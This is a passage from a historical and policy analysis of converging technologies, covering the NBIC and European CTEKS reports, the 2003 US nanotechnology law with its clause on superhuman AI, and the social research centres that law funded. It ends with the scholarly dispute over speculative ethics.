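The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of technological enthusiasm, attacked the volume mostly by quoting its predictions, including a doctorate in mathematics "with 'one click'", cosmetics that change with the wearer's mood and a humanity that resembles one interconnected brain. It also asked why a world of peace and harmony would need the weapons described in the security chapters. Some of this is unfair, since any workshop with seventy papers will produce a few silly ones. The journal's serious complaint was that the contributors assumed the technologies would improve life and discussed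 harms only in passing. Andler and colleagues are more generous, noting that NBIC's advocates raised questions about society, education and governance from the start and that every section of the volume discusses social consequences. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a paper can discuss consequences at length and expect nearly all of them to be good.

The critics disagreed. CNET reported that some doubted such science-fiction promises could ever come true, while The New Atlantis expected a rush "headlong into disaster". If the doubters were right, there was much less to fear. Philosophers took up that disagreement in the following years, arguing over whether the ethics of enhancement deserved so much attention.

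### The European report of 2004

The European Commission's foresight unit wrote about the American conferences in its June 2003 newsletter and announced plans for an expert group. The economic historian Kristine Bruland chaired the group, whose 25 members included scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann was its rapporteur, and *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004) presented its conclusions. The report's cover adds to the American prefixes "nano", "bio", "info" and "cogno" with others including "socio", "anthro", "philo", "eco" and "urbo".

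The Europeans started with what people might want to use the fields for, whereas the Americans had started with what the fields had in common. The European group noticed that existing research agendas all took the form "converging technologies for" some goal, followed by a list of disciplines. In the American case the goal was human performance. A Norwegian researcher, Stig Omholt, had suggested converging technologies for waters in which salmon thrive, a project that would draw on genomics, environmental science and economics. The group therefore defined converging technologies as "enabling technologies and knowledge systems that enable each other" in pursuit of a common goal. An enabling technology makes many kinds of application possible and is not dedicated to any one of them. Nanotechnology and biology can enable each other, for example, because biologists can use nanotechnology for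 new probes and sensors, and nanotechnologists can use the existing mechanisms in living cells for recognising a target and carrying something to it.

Under this definition, the list of fields depends on the goal, and the group saw the need to choose a goal as an opportunity for public policy. It named its approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society (CTEKS), after the EU's strategy of building a knowledge-based economy, and declined to commit Europe to any single agenda.

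To find suitable goals, the members wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020. The scenarios differed in whether public resistance to technology mattered, whether European policy fostered cultural diversity or tried to overcome it, and whether economic growth came before social and environmental justice. Research on health, education and information infrastructure looked worthwhile and generally popular in every scenario. Environment and energy also mattered in every scenario, though the public would argue about them in some. The group proposed starting with these five areas, and suggested projects on machine processing of Europe's many languages, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate energy and recycle waste.

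The definition is broad enough to include the obesity project, which covers genetics, physiology, nutrition, the psychology of eating disorders, food companies and the portrayal of bodies in advertising. These topics may well belong in one research programme, but they share no hazard that a regulator could address. Nordmann's group insisted that CTEKS was more than a new label for multidisciplinary research, but any multidisciplinary project with a clear purpose seems to qualify.

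### Social scientists inside the programme

The group wanted social scientists and ethicists to help choose the goals, and it proposed two procedures. Under "Widening the Circles of Convergence", researchers would meet in small workshops to suggest goals, hold conferences around the promising ones, and leave with partners and draft funding proposals. Under "EuroSpecs", planners would start from a European need and publish design specifications, as a city does for an architectural competition, and researchers would submit designs. The best designs would get detailed plans covering costs, obstacles and timetables. Scientists, ethicists and non-governmental organisations would then compare each design with a political or regulatory solution, or with leaving the matter to the market, before anyone issued a call for proposals.

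This partly answered Philip Kitcher's objection that ethicists in the genome programme did too little to steer the science. Under EuroSpecs, ethicists could have argued that a problem needed a law instead of a device. But Nordmann adds that EuroSpecs would rely mainly on the technical researchers, since only they could assess what was feasible. The other participants would refine and select the agendas.

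The report also recommends a permanent observatory to follow research as it happens. It calls for "accompanying research" as well, an established German practice of running social studies alongside technical projects. The members thought companies would benefit too. They argued that resistance is part of how societies choose among technologies, and that dealing with public concerns early would reduce the need for regulation later.

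### Engineering for the mind

The group's best-known disagreement with the Americans was over enhancement. It distinguished engineering *of* the mind and body, such as implants that alter how a brain works, from engineering *for* them, such as tools that help people find information or track their health. It wanted European research to concentrate on the tools.

One reason was the members' fear that people who came to see themselves as perfectible machines would lose the ordinary ideas of freedom and meaning on which moral choice depends. They also doubted that enhancement would work as advertised, and illustrated this with a short science fiction story in which companies start selling brain implants that give access to expert knowledge. Two years later, 5% of the implants have never worked, and another 5% of users have lost access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to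 close their eyes or otherwise stop to concentrate, and a few people have suffered brain damage or gone mad. A voice-operated wristband that has already been on sale for several years does the same job, and the implants fail. The story addressed a weakness in the debate, since both enthusiasts and critics tended to assume that implants would work and that everybody would then want one.

The report also makes a less familiar economic argument, that the boundary between therapy and enhancement can depend partly on who pays. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden were developing an artificial hand that a patient could control with nerve or brain signals. A company selling the hand as a mass product would need a market beyond disabled people, and would look for military, entertainment or enhancement uses. If a health service provided it instead, with careful fitting and long training for each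 patient, the hand could remain a treatment.

The group admitted that its preferred approach also had problems. Video games can change how people think without acting on the brain directly, so designing tools can also be a way of designing the mind. Health monitors might make anxious people more anxious. The report describes a hypothetical computerised "talking head" that counsels patients with simple depression, and does not settle whether such systems would soothe people or deprive them of the human attention they were really missing.

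### Risks of convergence and risks of the parts

Nordmann's group sorted risks by origin. Some were downsides of the expected benefits. Others might come from companies or countries outside the European scheme, or from a failure of the scheme itself. The rest, such as toxic nanoparticles, genetic screening and invasions of privacy, were "inherited" from the contributing fields. The group left these out of its discussion because they were not specific to convergence and expert bodies were already dealing with them. The inherited risks included most of the hazards for which anyone had much evidence in 2004.

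Most of the dangers that the European report attributed to convergence concerned control. Sensors and computers would disappear into the surroundings, where people might not know who was using them, who benefited or how to switch them off. People would hand decisions to machines for convenience or security, and gradually lose the skill to make those decisions and the responsibility for them. This resembles the scenario of dependence that Joy had taken from Kaczynski, but it is much milder and doesn't require machines to be cleverer than humans. The report also warned that a technical fix for every environmental problem could make people complacent about consumption.

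The group saw AI as a serious danger when armies used it. It wrote that powerful computers, new levels of AI and better robots could lead to autonomous fighting machines that, once launched, might allow no human input into a decision to kill. It asked the EU to work for preventive limits on military robots and to keep its own programme strictly separate from military ambitions. Its American example was the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2002, where 44 professors were working towards a light battlesuit that would add muscular strength and stop bullets. The group conceded that the institute had perhaps received more attention than it deserved. It worried most that uncertainty about what such weapons could do might set off an arms race that nobody could negotiate about. It still thought the EU should fund research on detecting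 and neutralising biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### What governments funded

The expert group mainly asked the EU to make CTEKS a research priority. The next framework programme, the EU's main research budget for 2007 to 2013, did not include convergence among its ten themes, but covered it within the nanotechnology theme. Andler and colleagues report that "converging sciences and technologies" became a central concept in EU funding for nanosciences and nanotechnologies. So in Europe, too, funding for convergence came largely from the nanotechnology budget.

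The EU also funded research on convergence. The EMCOTEC project examined where ordinary cooperation between disciplines ends and convergence begins. Another project, CONTECS, produced the study by Andler and colleagues.

Other governments mostly commissioned forecasts. Canada's National Research Council ran a foresight project in 2003 called "Bio-Systemics Synthesis", which added ecological science to the NBIC fields and focused on health, food and ecosystems. Canada's defence research agency also looked into convergence. In Germany, a national foresight exercise included "personal enhancement", which the participating cognitive scientists considered worth researching but participants from the health field did not.

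### The CONTECS study

CONTECS ran from February 2006 to April 2008. Its task was to propose a research agenda on convergence for the social sciences and humanities. Its eleven authors came from two research centres in Karlsruhe, the University of Oxford's business school and the École normale supérieure in Paris. They began with the main policy documents and the scholarly literature, and discussed their first results with about 20 experts at a workshop in Brussels in October 2006. They then interviewed researchers and leading figures from the NBIC and CTEKS debates, held another workshop in Paris a year later, and presented a draft agenda at a final conference in Brussels.

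The most useful part of the study compares the visions with laboratory work. The team went through the American and European documents and found more than 100 fields in which somebody claimed or expected convergence. With the help of technical experts, they sorted these by subject, method and how often the documents mentioned them, and arrived at eight areas:

- brain research, including attempts to enhance mental abilities
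- biomedicine and the enhancement of the body
- synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms
- connections between people and machines
- sensors
- software that recognises patterns
- computer models of the world
- robots, along with other intelligent devices and programs

For each area, they compared the visions in the policy documents with the state of the art, which they took from review articles, engineering and science journals, and interviews with specialists. They reasoned that if the visions were remote, policy makers were more likely to have imposed convergence on science as an aim, and that if the visions were close to the state of the art, the idea could plausibly have come from the researchers themselves. This is a rough indicator, because scientists also set themselves remote goals and policy makers can attach a label to work that is nearly finished.

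The visions were considerably ahead of the research in all eight areas. The gap was widest in brain enhancement, physical enhancement and synthetic biology. Laboratories in neuroscience and biomedicine were working on better treatments, and enhancing healthy people was not an explicit goal of their projects. In almost all the other areas, which included robots and intelligent software, the team expected the visions to become applications before long.

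The study found that neuroscience, biomedicine and synthetic biology were combining methods from once-separate fields, and it described these three areas as setting the pace of convergence. They were also where rapid progress came with the most overblown expectations. Some pairs and trios of NBIC fields were converging, but the study found little sign of spectacular advances involving all four, and it recommended examining the smaller combinations instead. AI was a special case because it was an established field that already drew on several disciplines. Convergence gave it a new heading and some encouragement to cooperate more closely.

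Andler and colleagues found little support for the claim that everything meets at the nanoscale. Very little of cognitive science dealt with anything that small, apart from molecular neuroscience, which they placed at the field's outer fringe. Most cognitive scientists thought about the mind at several levels and considered the lowest ones largely irrelevant to the higher ones. Andler and colleagues also cited analyses of publication data by Joachim Schummer and others that found no evidence that the nanosciences had integrated their disciplines. Schummer argued that size is a poor basis for a common field because far too many different objects are small.

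### Who used the term

Most of the scientists the CONTECS team interviewed had not heard of NBIC convergence, even when they worked where the fields overlapped. Some said they paid lip service to it to get money and otherwise ignored it. Industry had made no specific investments because of it. The team thought convergence was mainly a concept for politicians and research managers, but warned that there was not yet enough evidence to be sure, since an idea might guide researchers without their noticing.

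According to Andler and colleagues, NBIC came out of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and its planners seem to have conceived it largely as a successor programme to keep the funding coming, so its "grand visions" have to be judged with that in mind. Interviews in the United States suggested that people there had not taken these visions at face value. The country never had a national policy on converging technologies or a national debate about them, though Europeans often assumed that it did. The law that Congress passed in 2003 was about nanotechnology. The European Commission had convened 25 experts partly in response to an American initiative that was much smaller than it looked from Brussels. Rip and Voß describe a similar reaction among governments in the nanotechnology funding race.

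This account is open to question because the motives of the NBIC planners are inferred from interviews and circumstances. The CONTECS researchers also had a stake in their conclusions, since they were writing a funding agenda for social scientists and recommended more funding for social scientists. If anything, this would have given them a reason to exaggerate the importance of convergence, so their finding that scientists barely knew the term is more credible.

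Roco and Bainbridge thought convergence was going well. By their account, many people had noticed the disciplines drawing together before 2001, notably the biologist E. O. Wilson in an influential 1998 book, and the workshop made the trend visible and prompted much scholarship. Roco edited another volume with Carlo Montemagno in 2004, and he and Bainbridge edited two more in 2006, one titled *Progress in Convergence*. All three volumes discussed the role of the social sciences and humanities at length. Roco was still arguing for convergence in another report in 2013.

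The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Andler and colleagues also found a growing literature, including special journal issues and conference sessions, but ethicists, technology assessors and science policy scholars produced most of it. The concept was hardly visible in the natural sciences and engineering. By 2008 convergence had succeeded as a subject of discussion, and Roco and Bainbridge were measuring that success when they pointed to scholarship. It also described how some laboratories worked, though scientists there would probably have done the same work without the name.

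The CONTECS team was unsure whether to treat the social questions together or separately. Some might be specific to convergence, but many arise with any new technology, and others belong to one application. The team also complained that scholars were concentrating almost exclusively on enhancement. It said that data protection, privacy, and liability for autonomous systems needed attention too and could change society just as much.

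## The 2003 US nanotechnology law and the social research it funded

While European experts were still debating convergence, the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology alone. President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, Public Law 108-153, on 3 December 2003. It put the NNI, until then a presidential programme, into statute. The act funds and organises research and does not ban or license anything, but its provisions on society deal with self-replicating machines, enhanced human intelligence and superhuman AI, most of which Joy had written about three years earlier.

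### What the law requires

In section 2(b)(10) of the law, the U.S. Congress told the programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". It gave two examples, the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of AI "which exceeds human capacity". Toxic particles, the hazard for which there was the most evidence, are covered only by the word "environmental".

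The same paragraph prescribes four methods. The programme has to set up research on societal concerns and publish the results widely. Its nanotechnology research centres have to include work on those concerns. It has to integrate social research with the technical research "insofar as possible", a requirement that went further than the genome project's ELSI programme. It also has to hold regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels or consensus conferences, a Danish format in which lay people question experts and then write joint recommendations.

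Section 5 provides for a review every three years by the National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the national academies. Congress attached two one-off studies to the first review. One was on whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures, could be used for manufacturing. The other, in section 5(c), was to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. It had to cover six topics:

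- self-replicating nanoscale machines
- the release of such machines into nature
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the enhancement of human intelligence
- the use of nanotechnology in developing AI

Section 9 adds an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center, which was to study societal, ethical, legal and workforce implications and recommend ways of preventing problems.

Section 6 of the act authorises a total of $3.68 billion for the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The NSF and the Department of Energy account for 87% of this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the only one of the five agencies whose main job is to protect people from hazards, is authorised $24.8 million, or 0.7%. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to appropriate the money each year, although *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure* (Carlson, 2003) reported that Congress was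 "dedicating" nearly $3.7 billion. Senator Hillary Clinton, a sponsor, warned colleagues that the act by itself would not produce "an extra dime" for research.

### How AI got into the bill

Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Science, and Michael Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, introduced the House bill in February 2003. On 9 April the committee held the hearing recorded in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The witnesses included the chemist Vicki Colvin, the political scientist Langdon Winner, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and Ray Kurzweil.

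Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told the committee that nanotechnology would increasingly overlap with biotechnology and AI. He expected most technology to be nanotechnology by the 2020s, when computers would have more capacity than the human brain and researchers would be finishing copying its design. In his spoken summary, he presented this as good news. The dangers he discussed were self-replicating machines and, more urgently, engineered germs. He repeated his case against relinquishment and considered existing safety rules sufficient for nanoparticles. He also called it "appropriate and constructive" to spend 3 to 5% of the budget on social research, as the genome project had done.

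The AI wording came from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee. When the committee amended the bill on 1 May, he proposed that research on societal concerns cover the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". Members adopted this by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). They also accepted his proposal for a study of safe nanotechnology, whose topics included AI and "human brain extenders". In its explanation of the bill, the committee asked for efforts to address technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today".

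Sherman explained his reasoning on the House floor on 7 May (Congressional Record, 2003). He described two routes to new levels of intelligence: genetic engineering, or "wet" nanotechnology, and computer engineering, or "dry" nanotechnology. He said the result might protect humanity, compete with it, or regard people as pets. He recalled that Einstein and others had written to President Roosevelt about nuclear fission in 1939, and that nuclear weapons existed within a decade. He did not expect the questions about intelligence to arise in the 2000s, but he thought working out how to deal with them would take more than ten years.

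Sherman defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include computer engineering and genetics, which helps explain why a clause on superhuman AI could seem to belong in a nanotechnology law. Under that definition, he did not need to show that molecular machines would lead to AI. Kurzweil had used the word almost as loosely, pointing out that the features of ordinary electronics were already small enough to count as nanotechnology by some definitions.

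Sherman seems to have had the idea for the clause before Kurzweil testified, though the testimony may well have helped. He proposed the clause three weeks after the hearing, and Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) describes him as "particularly animated" there. In *Issues of the Day*, a later speech to the House, Sherman (2023) again described a race between genetic engineers and computer engineers, and dated his first remarks on "engineered intelligence" to 2000, though this was his own recollection two decades later.

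The Senate had its own bill, and the version its commerce committee approved in September did not mention AI. A substitute text, which the sponsors worked out with the House committee's leaders, added the wording on AI. The earlier phrase "nonhuman intelligence" had become AI "which exceeds human capacity", which is narrower because a program can be intelligent without exceeding human capacity. The Senate passed the substitute on 18 November. The House passed the same text two days later (Congressional Record, 2003).

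Nobody in the Senate discussed the clause. In the Congressional Record (2003) for 18 November, nine senators speak about the bill, mostly about jobs, medicine and foreign competition, and none mentions AI. John Sununu, a New Hampshire Republican, came closest when he noted fears of a "super-race" and of tiny machines that dominate humans. He called the possible dangers "remote and avoidable" and said the bill gave such matters more emphasis than he would have considered necessary, but he let it pass. The clause is therefore good evidence that one congressman was worried about superhuman AI and that his colleagues were willing to go along with him, but weak evidence that Congress as a whole had considered the subject.

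### What changed on the way to the final text

| Version | Machine intelligence | Money for social research | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 2003 | "Possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | No fixed amount; members rejected a 5% share | Members rejected compulsory citizens' panels |
| Senate committee, September 2003 | No mention | $5 million a year for a preparedness centre | General public outreach |
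| Law, December 2003 | AI "which exceeds human capacity" | A preparedness centre, with no sum reserved | Citizens' panels and other events, "as appropriate" |

Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, had wanted to reserve 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications, the same share as the genome project. The House bill provided $2.36 billion over three years, so this would have been about $118 million. Sherman argued that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, describes a lively debate that touched on grey goo, which was in the news because of Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*. The committee rejected the 5% but agreed that the programme should report each year what it spent on these concerns. This would show Congress how small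 the amount was, but did not require anyone to increase it.

Winner recommended citizens' panels in his testimony. The committee voted down an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas that would have required them, but the final law names them as one possible way to gather public input.

The House committee had ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, when it might arrive and what research it would need. The final text replaced this with a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists were already doing and nobody disputed. The change suited scientists who, like Smalley, wanted to keep Drexler's machines out of the programme, although the congressional documents do not record who asked for it. Section 5(c) still covered self-replicating machines, so Congress ordered a study of how to govern them without directly asking whether anyone could build them.

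Several supporters hoped the social research would make nanotechnology easier to sell. The House committee wrote that considering the impacts early would improve public acceptance of the products. Ralph Hall, its senior Democrat, mentioned the trouble that nuclear power and genetically modified food had run into, and said scientists could not simply tell people "Trust us, it is safe". In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, who had pushed for the preparedness centre, said citizens needed assurance that the technology was "safe and non-threatening". Hall wanted the research done before anyone gave that assurance, while Hollings's statement made less allowance for the possibility that the centre would find a serious problem.

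### The 2006 review

The National Research Council published its first review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006, after the law's June 2005 deadline. The reviewers interpreted the self-assembly study broadly and also examined Drexler's proposals. They concluded that calculations could not yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing systems he proposed might become, and they favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. They were more open to Drexler's ideas than Smalley had been, but they did not give him a research programme.

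The study of responsible development became a chapter mostly about the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. The reviewers found too little research to assess those risks rigorously and recommended doing more. They proposed no separate standards or strategies for encryption, defensive technologies or enhanced intelligence, and none of their recommendations dealt with AI.

This is easy to defend as a judgement about priorities in 2006. Factory workers were already handling nanoparticles, while superhuman AI did not exist, and chemists and materials scientists were poorly placed to assess it. Congress had nevertheless asked whether standards or strategies were needed, and saying that they were not needed yet would have answered the question. Because Congress had put the question about AI in a nanotechnology law, it went to people who had little reason to find it interesting.

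### The two centres

In October 2005 the NSF funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society instead of a single preparedness centre. Arizona State University received $6.2 million over five years for one, and the University of California, Santa Barbara received $5 million for the other. The NSF also funded smaller projects at Harvard and the University of South Carolina at the same time. It renewed both centres in 2010 for about five more years.

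The first two grants together came to about $2.2 million a year, less than half of what the Senate committee had wanted to reserve for one centre and about 0.24% of the average annual sum in the 2003 law. They were an even smaller share of all federal nanotechnology spending, because the law's sum left out the Department of Defense, one of the largest funders. The NNI's budget line for education and societal dimensions was larger, at roughly 2 to 3% of spending in the later 2000s, but much of it paid for teaching and museum exhibits.

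The Santa Barbara centre, which the anthropologist Barbara Herr Harthorn directed for most of its existence, studied the history of nanotechnology, its development in China and other countries, and how people perceive its risks. At Arizona State, the political scientist David Guston made human enhancement one of the main themes. This was the first of the two examples that Congress had put in section 2(b)(10). Neither centre had a research programme on the second, superhuman AI.

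### Anticipatory governance

Guston's centre called its approach anticipatory governance. It aims to steer a technology while it is still taking shape, using foresight, public engagement and joint work between social scientists and laboratory researchers. Foresight here means preparing for several plausible futures, not predicting which one will happen. The approach responds to Collingridge's dilemma by proposing that, if nobody can know a technology's effects early enough, people can at least practise noticing and responding to them.

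The practical method was real-time technology assessment, which Guston and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz had proposed in 2002. Older technology assessment produced expert reports for legislators, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did until it closed in 1995. Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessment to run alongside the research and feed back into it. They proposed case studies of comparable past technologies, maps of who was researching what, surveys of public attitudes and media coverage, and exercises in which scientists and citizens discussed possible outcomes and choices.

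### A social scientist in the laboratory

The law's call to integrate social and technical research led to some unusual experiments. Erik Fisher, who later joined the Arizona State centre, conducted one as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado. He worked in the engineer Roop Mahajan's laboratory, where researchers were studying carbon nanotubes. Fisher met graduate researchers regularly as their work went on to discuss the decisions they were making. For each decision, they went through the opportunity, the considerations that bore on it, the alternatives and the possible outcomes. He called the method midstream modulation because it takes place after funders have approved the research and before regulators act on the product.

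Fisher found that social considerations were already part of technical decisions, though the researchers seldom stated them. Discussing them changed some practices, including how people handled health and environmental hazards. A later project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, extended the approach by placing ten doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries.

This is decent evidence that a patient outsider can change how researchers work in the laboratory, but it is less clear how far the result generalises. The laboratories had agreed to take part, and the person who reported the changes had usually tried to bring them about. A graduate student could also have made the changes without altering the purpose of the project. Weekly conversations might lead a researcher to choose a safer solvent, but they are unlikely to convince the researcher that the grant should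 have funded something else.

### Citizens on human enhancement

In March 2008, the Arizona State centre and its partners ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement. The 74 participants were split into six groups, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Each group met in person for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, participants from all six sites met online and questioned experts. They all worked from the same background document, and each group wrote its own report.

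The groups broadly agreed that treating illness should come before enhancing healthy people, that existing regulators might not cope, that only the rich might benefit, and that the public needed better information. Surveys before and after the forum found that participants had become somewhat less confident that the benefits of enhancement would outweigh the risks. Because everyone had read the same document, the agreement among the six groups is less impressive than if they had reached it independently.

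A smaller study from Santa Barbara supports part of the result. In 2007 Harthorn, the British psychologist Nick Pidgeon and colleagues held four workshops in California and Wales, two on energy and two on health and enhancement. Participants in both countries talked more about benefits than risks, and were much more positive about energy than about health and enhancement. The technology's purpose affected their views more than their country did. If so, asking the public about "nanotechnology" in general would not be very informative.

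### What the research influenced

Guston and his colleagues could reasonably say that they had done what section 2(b)(10) required. They had integrated social research into laboratories, involved the public and trained a generation of scholars. The methods also spread to other subjects. In 2010 Arizona State helped found a network for citizen assessments of technology, and in 2014 the network ran forums for NASA on its asteroid plans.

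There is much less evidence that the work affected what the government funded or regulated. No agency had to respond to the citizens' forum, and the social scientists had no say over the large technical budgets. Federal regulators dealt with nanomaterials mainly under existing laws on chemicals, food and drugs, as Kurzweil had recommended. In 2017, the EPA used the toxic substances law of 1976 to issue a rule requiring companies to report information on nanoscale chemicals, and it was concerned with ordinary chemical exposure.

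Guston defended anticipatory governance by arguing that it builds a general capacity in society, so its success shouldn't be measured by counting changed regulations. He has a point, since a fire drill is worthwhile even in a year without fires, but his argument also makes it very hard to show that the programme failed. A fairer test would be whether people who had been through these exercises handled a later technology better than people who had not, which the centres were not set up to measure. They shared about $2 million a year and had no authority, so they could hardly have redirected a billion-dollar programme. The modest effects they reported are probably close to what such an arrangement can achieve.

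Both centres closed when their NSF funding ended around 2016. By then Arizona State had created a School for the Future of Innovation in Society, with Guston as its first director, and the school carried on much of the work.

The wording on AI outlasted them. *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), the law's chapter in the United States Code, still contains both the clause on superhuman AI and the order for a study. Amendments in January 2017 changed the outside reviews from every three years to every four, replacing "triennial" with "quadrennial" throughout the section. As a result, the code now requires the one-time study of self-replicating machines and AI as part of the "first quadrennial review". Read literally, the amended text orders the study a second time, though Congress almost certainly did not intend this.

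## The dispute over speculative ethics, 2004–2012

In 2008 the CONTECS team complained that scholars wrote about little except enhancement. The literature they were criticizing was only a few years old. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science, and that only closing the gap quickly could avert a moratorium on nanomaterials. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) listed a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports that had appeared since then, but they thought most of this work was about the wrong questions.

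### How enhancement became the main subject

In October 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President Bush, published *Beyond Therapy*. The council, chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, considered four things people might want from biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It asked what people would lose even if the products were safe and everyone could afford them. It argued, for instance, that an athlete who wins because of a drug has less claim to the victory as a personal achievement. The council wanted to start a public discussion and did not propose laws.

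Much of *Beyond Therapy* concerned products already on sale, such as steroids, antidepressants and stimulants for restless children. The debate on converging technologies added brain implants, new senses and indefinitely long lives, which nobody could provide. The two discussions merged easily, since both were about whether people should try to improve on human nature. This probably helps explain why enhancement became so prominent in the ethics of nanotechnology. The American convergence workshop had promised enhancement and a presidential council had objected to it, so ethicists already had arguments on both sides.

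Springer launched the journal *NanoEthics* in 2007, with a subtitle about the ethics of technologies that converge at the nanoscale. Its contributors soon questioned whether that was a subject at all. Allhoff (2007), in *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics*, argued that nanoethics could only be as coherent as nanotechnology itself. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, found that the early debate had concentrated on establishing that the field was legitimate. The journal later kept its name but changed its subtitle to refer to new and emerging technologies in general. For example, Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, discussed there how people should judge the plausibility of imagined futures, whatever the technology.

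Some nanotechnology researchers found little in this literature that was relevant to their work. In *Just a Cog in the Machine* (2015), two engineering doctoral students at Berkeley, writing with an ethicist, recall that the nanoethics texts they read seemed too speculative and too often about other technologies. Two readers are a very small sample, but the field most needed to reach readers like them.

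### From "if" to "then"

The best-known attack on speculative ethics, *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), appeared in the journal's first issue. Nordmann criticised both supporters and opponents of enhancement for assuming that it was coming.

Nordmann criticised a pattern of argument he called "foreshortening the conditional". A writer starts with the harmless claim that if a certain technology became possible, it would raise a certain ethical question, then discusses the question as though the technology were on its way. The question now seems to need an immediate answer, so anyone who would rather wait looks negligent, and attention shifts from present problems to an imagined future. In Nordmann's most extreme illustration, the statement "if we could defeat ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality was like murder" turns into the accusation that people who doubt such research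 are complicit in murder.

One of Nordmann's examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. The minutes recorded that paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes forecast that, "assuming a similar rate of progress", communication might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that they neither claimed nor questioned that the trend would continue. They relied on readers' familiarity with Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to make the forecast seem safe.

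The date does not even follow from the figures. At eight bits a character, ordinary speech of 160 words a minute comes to roughly 7,700 bits a minute. Patients would have reached that speed in about 2013 if the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but only about four words a minute by 2020 if it had kept rising by 38 bits every four years.

Nordmann's deeper objection was that there was no trend to extend. Spelling by concentrating on a screen was not an early form of transmitting thoughts, and philosophers had not settled whether a thought is located in one person's brain at all. In 2023 two Californian research groups turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at up to 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal speech. Their devices avoided the philosophical problem by picking up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, which required no theory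 of thought. The workshop had still been too optimistic about the date.

He also thought such speculation wasted ethical concern, which is a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes for deep brain stimulation, which can relieve tremors and severe depression but also alters patients' moods at the flick of a switch. Nordmann and Rip later gave remote monitoring of patients as another example, since it was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

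This argument needs evidence that speculative work displaces other work in ethics. Nordmann and Rip counted publications on nanoethics but did not count how many were speculative. A year earlier, Andler and colleagues had reported that research on convergence was already moving towards less visionary topics.

Nordmann's last argument was that nobody can coherently imagine a better kind of human being. He asked whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start beating each other up. The argument applies at most to enhancement, because people can understand that a new technology might kill them without imagining a transformed self.

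### The case for speculating

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Nick Bostrom, was one of the people Nordmann had criticized. Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no guidance while they were still deciding what to pursue. She considered the question of speculation a distraction. She thought ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and that a problem does not matter more just because it already exists or is likely to arise.

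Her strongest point was that, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely disaster is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is an expected 1,000 deaths. Early work that could prevent a tenth of them would be worth as much as a project certain to save 100 lives. An ethicist who considered only likely or "credible" threats would leave such cases out and might neglect the most valuable work available.

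The calculation requires the probability of the disaster and the share of the harm that early work would prevent, and nobody had either number for mind-reading implants. Nordmann could reply that a made-up probability is no better than none, and that an ethicist writing decades ahead will rarely know which device needs a safeguard. Roache could answer that anyone who leaves the scenario out also assigns it a number, zero. Both replies are reasonable, and they differ mainly on how much anyone can usefully do before the technology takes shape, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

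Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher and technology assessor, took a position between them in 2010. He accepted that speculation had a place but wanted its claims to knowledge examined first. An assessor would separate the parts of an imagined future that rest on present knowledge from those its author has extrapolated or assumed. Anyone can compare how well supported these parts are, even though nobody can check the future itself. In a later chapter, *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, Grunwald insisted that reflection on the speculative parts belongs to an exploratory philosophy and is never applied ethics. In his view, such philosophy can clarify what people think about knowledge and human nature, but it cannot guide a regulator's decisions.

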